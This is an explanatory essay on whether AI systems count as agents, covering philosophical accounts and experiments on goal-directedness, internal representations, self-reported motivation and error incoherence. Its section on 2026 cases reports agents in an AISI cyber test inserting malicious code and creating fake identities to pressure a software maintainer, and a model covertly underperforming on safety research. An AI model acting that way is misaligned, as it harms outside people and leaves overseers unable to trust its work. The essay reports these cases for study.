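On the least demanding account, which Sutton borrowed from Dennett, a system has a goal if it is useful to think of it as having one. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this as the minimum for agency. He adds that the system must aim for certain states in many different situations and try to maintain them when something disturbs it. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful conditions. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state it keeps seeking, and saying that it "wants" to get sums right doesn't help us predict anything.

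Dung thinks a sufficiently complex pretrained language model has a goal, which is to predict text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a calculator has none. The model gives a good prediction for whatever text it receives, much as the calculator gives a correct sum, and neither does anything to bring about a particular state. One difference is that we can explain the calculator without mentioning goals, while nobody can follow a language model's billions of calculations. But if that difference is why the model counts as having a goal, it might no longer have one once we understood its mechanism better.

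List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids this by treating a useful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as the definition of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability. He defines an intentional agent as something that pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how they should be. He argues that we have good reason to see many AI systems this way. Describing a system's algorithm doesn't rule out beliefs, any more than describing someone's neurons rules out her reasons for voting.

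A common objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that only produces text that statistically fits its input. List replies that beliefs may be useful for producing such text. For example, a system that has to complete directions from Prague to Toronto will do better if something inside it works like a map. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably tracked places and dates.

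This is a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't cover desires. An accurate picture of the world is useful whatever one's goals, and Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to have such a picture with no preferences at all. List also argues that people who want explainable AI have a reason to build systems with stable goals. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether existing systems have them.

### Learning from later consequences

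A more demanding account looks at how a system came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agents must learn to respond selectively to their surroundings. A bird that finds red pellets tasty, for instance, learns to peck when it sees red. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets this condition because it learned to answer "panda" when it detects a panda, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

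Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Its training compared each label with the correct one, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an action can be worth taking just because of what it leads to. Suppose a program can open a chest worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door worth nothing into a room worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, it learns to value the door at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it chooses the door. He concludes that a system is an agent if it learned to select its outputs through a process that takes such consequences into account.

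On this account, a pretrained language model isn't an agent. Nothing it produced during pretraining affected what it read next, so it couldn't have learned to choose words that set up later ones. Doing so would help when people use it to write a long text, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does cite studies finding that some models settle on later words before writing the ones in between. Butlin had considered this possibility, and says that looking ahead isn't agency if its only purpose is to predict the next word.

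Whether reinforcement learning makes a language model an agent can depend on what counts as one output. Butlin excludes systems that only solve "bandit" problems, such as finding out which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. A model might write a 500-word answer and get a single score for it. If each word is an output, training can reinforce a good opening because of what it leads to. If the whole answer is one output, the model is only solving a bandit problem. A model that learns to repair software over hundreds of steps is an agent on either reading, since each command changes the files it will see next.

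Butlin also thinks history matters more than present behaviour. If engineers trained a second network to copy every move of a game-playing network trained by reinforcement learning, the two would play identically, but only the original would be an agent. The original would still be an agent even if its weights never changed again. On this view, a language model doesn't stop being an agent when its developers stop training it.

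If the copy plays just as well, agency in this sense isn't part of the ability to play. Agency may still be needed for the ability to arise, because someone or something had to produce the moves that the copy learned from. Pretraining is similar, since people wrote much of the text to achieve something. So a pretrained model's abilities may depend on the goals of the people who wrote its training text, even if the model itself has none.

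### Agency in several dimensions

Dung doubts that a single line between agents and everything else is informative enough. He measures agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks out some states and avoids others. At a higher level, it chooses actions by combining what they lead to with how valuable those outcomes are.
- **Autonomy:** it can start acting without a prompt and relies on what it has learned more than on built-in knowledge.
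- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without someone else having to carry out its decisions.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality:** it acts on beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and change them.

He says one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. It may therefore be impossible to rank a cat and a coding model overall, because the cat starts acting by itself and the model can plan a longer project.

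When Dung was writing, a typical chatbot scored nothing for autonomy or efficacy, because it waited for a prompt and produced only text. Tools now let models run programs and control robots, which increases their efficacy. Autonomy can be even easier to add. A timer that sends a model the word "continue" every minute would let it keep acting without a person prompting it, without any change to the model. Some of the five dimensions therefore describe how people have set up a system as much as what it can do.

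Bacteria have at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so none of these requires much intelligence. Dung expects planning to be closely related to general intelligence, but we can't infer from such a relation which one produces the other.

Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, suggests that systems can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. On this view, a chess program would act for a reason when it gives up a knight because its search finds a checkmate. Dung considers this only a higher level of goal-directedness. He thinks an agent acts intentionally if it can also represent its reasons as reasons and accept or reject them. That ability would help a scientist decide whether her research question was a good one, but mice manage without it, and a very capable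 problem solver might too.

### Where to draw the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no description of a system settles whether it is an agent, because the answer also depends on choices made by whoever is asking. They require an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its actions, to have goals, and to adapt what it does to its inputs. For each requirement, they argue, we first have to choose a standard:

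- A person using a stick to feel their way could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description of it.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, unless we exclude goals that explain so little.
- A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

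They call such a set of choices a reference frame. They haven't yet defined the term exactly or formally proved their claim, but language models illustrate the claim well. The boundary could contain only a model's weights, or also the notes and software the model works with. If it contains only the weights, the model never adapts once training ends, but if it also contains the text of a conversation, the model adapts whenever someone corrects it. This is part of what Sutton and Patel disagreed about.

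Some frames are better than others for a given purpose, although Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a police officer has good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If we want to know whether a laboratory could leave a system to run an experiment, we should include the notes and tools the system would have, because they affect whether it can finish.

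### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, s]}}$$

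- $\pi$ is how the system really behaves, and $U$ is the goal we suspect it of having, written as a utility function.
- $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the choice, and $n$ is the number of options.
- $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour we would expect from something pursuing that goal with competence $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0, it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises it chooses the best option more and more often.
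- The formula uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still get some credit.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

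When MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world, perfect players scored lower as the goal area grew from one square to four. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because a player is more likely to get there by accident.

The measure depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish the mouse from AlexNet. For a classifier, a picture of a cat or a dog replaces the position of the cheese, and a label replaces the direction of movement. The same calculation then gives a classifier that is right 80% of the time a score of 0.19 for the goal of labelling correctly. Butlin would say that only the mouse could be an agent, because of how it learned.

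The score also depends on which goal we test. Like the twitching robot, any system with fixed responses gets the highest score for the "goal" of giving them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't reveal much. A low score can also mislead, because the system may be pursuing a goal nobody thought to test.

### Using the ability a model has

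If a model builds a poor tower from blocks, it may be bad at building or it may not be making full use of its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by testing each skill alone and calculating how well the model should do when it combines them:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

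$R$ is how well the task turns out. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model could average 18 cm by fully using its skill at measuring blocks. If its towers average only 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by using all the skill it has.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so averaging several would give a more accurate height. Every model took fewer measurements when building a tower than when its only task was to find a block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so.

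None of the models used its full ability on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on others, and tended to try again when a tower fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

The shortfall may have been due to a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The experiment measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. The researchers used models from early 2025 and earlier, and left out models that reason at length because those often invented the results of their actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but researchers could still test those agents with the same method.

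### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also try to separate ability from goals by looking at what a model represents internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigated mazes that it could see in full. It made more mistakes in larger mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. It also handled an intermediate goal, fetching a key, opening a door and reaching the exit in all 100 attempts.

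When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up 17% of the time. Three quarters of its wrong moves in those mazes were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

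They then trained small networks, called probes, to decode the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The probes identified about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the exit within two squares of its real position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches could be luck, since there are only four directions, but they suggest that the model sometimes headed for the exit but had the exit's location wrong.

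After the model had reasoned, the probes also identified its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They rarely recovered plans longer than a few moves.

None of this shows that the map caused the moves, since information can be readable from a model's activity without affecting what the model does. The researchers tried replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a different maze. This changed its moves only when they did it in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. For an agent to control an action, List also requires the action to depend on the agent's belief, so that the agent would have acted differently without it. The researchers found representations that could play this role but didn't establish that they do.

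### A devaluation test for language models

The useless key resembles the test that psychologists use on rats, since the model kept going for something that had no value. But the researchers hadn't first taught it that the key was valuable and then changed that. A closer version of the rat experiment could go like this:

1. Train several copies of a model by reinforcement learning in a text game. The command "pull" produces copper coins and "turn" produces glass beads, and each is worth a point.
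2. Give some copies coins directly, with neither command available, and deduct points whenever they keep one. Treat the other copies the same way with seashells, which neither command produces.
3. Return all the copies to the game, hide what each command produces, and count how often they use it.

As with the rats, if the copies that learned to avoid coins now choose "pull" less often than the other copies, they are goal-directed. If they don't, they may be acting from habit.

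Before concluding that the behavior is habit, the experimenters should check that the copies refuse coins offered directly, in case the devaluation was too weak. They should also check that the copies still know which command produces coins. The command names mustn't reveal which one does, since a model told to avoid coins would probably also avoid a command called "get coins".

Experimenters could vary the amount of training to test whether long practice turns goal-directed behaviour into habit in models, as it can in rats. They could also give a purely pretrained model a written record of the game in place of the first step. If the model passed, it would be choosing actions by the value of their outcomes without the kind of learning that Butlin requires. He allows for this, because he doesn't claim to mean the same thing by "having a goal" as the psychologists do.

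Passing the test would show that a model's choices depend on the results it expects, but not that the model has a drive, since the experimenters decided what earned points.

### Reports of motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a drive by asking five models to rate how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, on about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting from one to a billion got a low rating.

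The ratings also matched what the models did in separate sessions. When a model consistently preferred one of two tasks, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings were also positively correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41). Telling a model that its task was futile or meaningless reduced its effort and the quality of its answers, while offers of money and encouragement had mixed effects.

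Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that it exists as an internal state. Their results have simpler explanations. A model can't do a good job of counting to a billion, so the task itself could explain both the low rating and the poor result. The prompt about futility also included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

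Models may also have learned from human writing which tasks people enjoy. They reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a text-only model can't do. Participants in the study expected humans, but not AI models, to be keen on this. The stable preferences between tasks are better evidence of a standing motive, but imitation could produce those too. A stronger test would be whether a model gives up reward to do a task it reports preferring.

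### Whether errors follow a goal

Soares argued that a system that finishes long tasks must keep returning to its target. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while an incoherent one should fail differently on different attempts. They split the error into two parts:

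$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose a robot should deliver 10 parcels a day. If it always delivers 6, its squared error is 16, all of it bias. If it delivers 10 on half the days and 2 on the others, its average is also 6, so its squared bias is still 16. But each day's count is 4 above or below that average, which adds a variance of 16. Its total error is 32 and its incoherence is 0.5.

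Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, software to repair and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent they were, meaning that variance made up a larger share of their error. Longer attempts were more incoherent even when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the pattern. The longer attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

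Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent, while on the hardest ones they became less consistent or stayed about the same. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at continuing to move towards it.

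They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against Soares's prediction that capable systems will cling to unintended goals, but it doesn't contradict his point about finishing long tasks, because the incoherence score covers only errors. A system could also have a goal and still fail unpredictably, just as a climber may set out for the same summit ten times and turn back at a different place each time.

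The tests also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue it more consistently. Experience with newer systems is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests hadn't covered.

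### Assigned tasks and unassigned motives

Two cases from 2026 illustrate the difference between pursuing an assigned task too far and having a motive that nobody assigned. In July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to its *Incident Report* (2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into a software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

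In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Claude Mythos 5 had done this. The incident is strong evidence that a model can pursue a task by means nobody approved. It can be explained without assuming the model had a drive of its own, because the testers had supplied the task.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is better evidence of a motive that nobody assigned. The company reported that a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, although nobody had asked it to hold back. But the cause could be a narrow habit that certain task descriptions trigger rather than a standing preference.

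### Which systems count as agents

The accounts disagree most about pretrained models, and reinforcement learning makes a difference on only some of them.

| What makes something an agent | Pretrained model | Reinforcement-trained agent | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to explain its behaviour by supposing that it has goals | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| It acts on beliefs and desires | Some evidence of beliefs, little of desires | Plausibly | Yes, at least in complex animals |
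| It learned to choose outputs for what they make possible later | No | Yes, if its outputs affected its later inputs in training | Yes, if it learns this way |
| Its choices change when an outcome loses its value | Needs a devaluation test | Needs a devaluation test | Rats pass, unless the action has become a habit |
| It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | Uncertain | Uncertain | Humans, and perhaps other intelligent animals |
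| It produces or sustains itself and acts by its own standards | No | No | Yes |
| It meets the conditions for agency within a chosen frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
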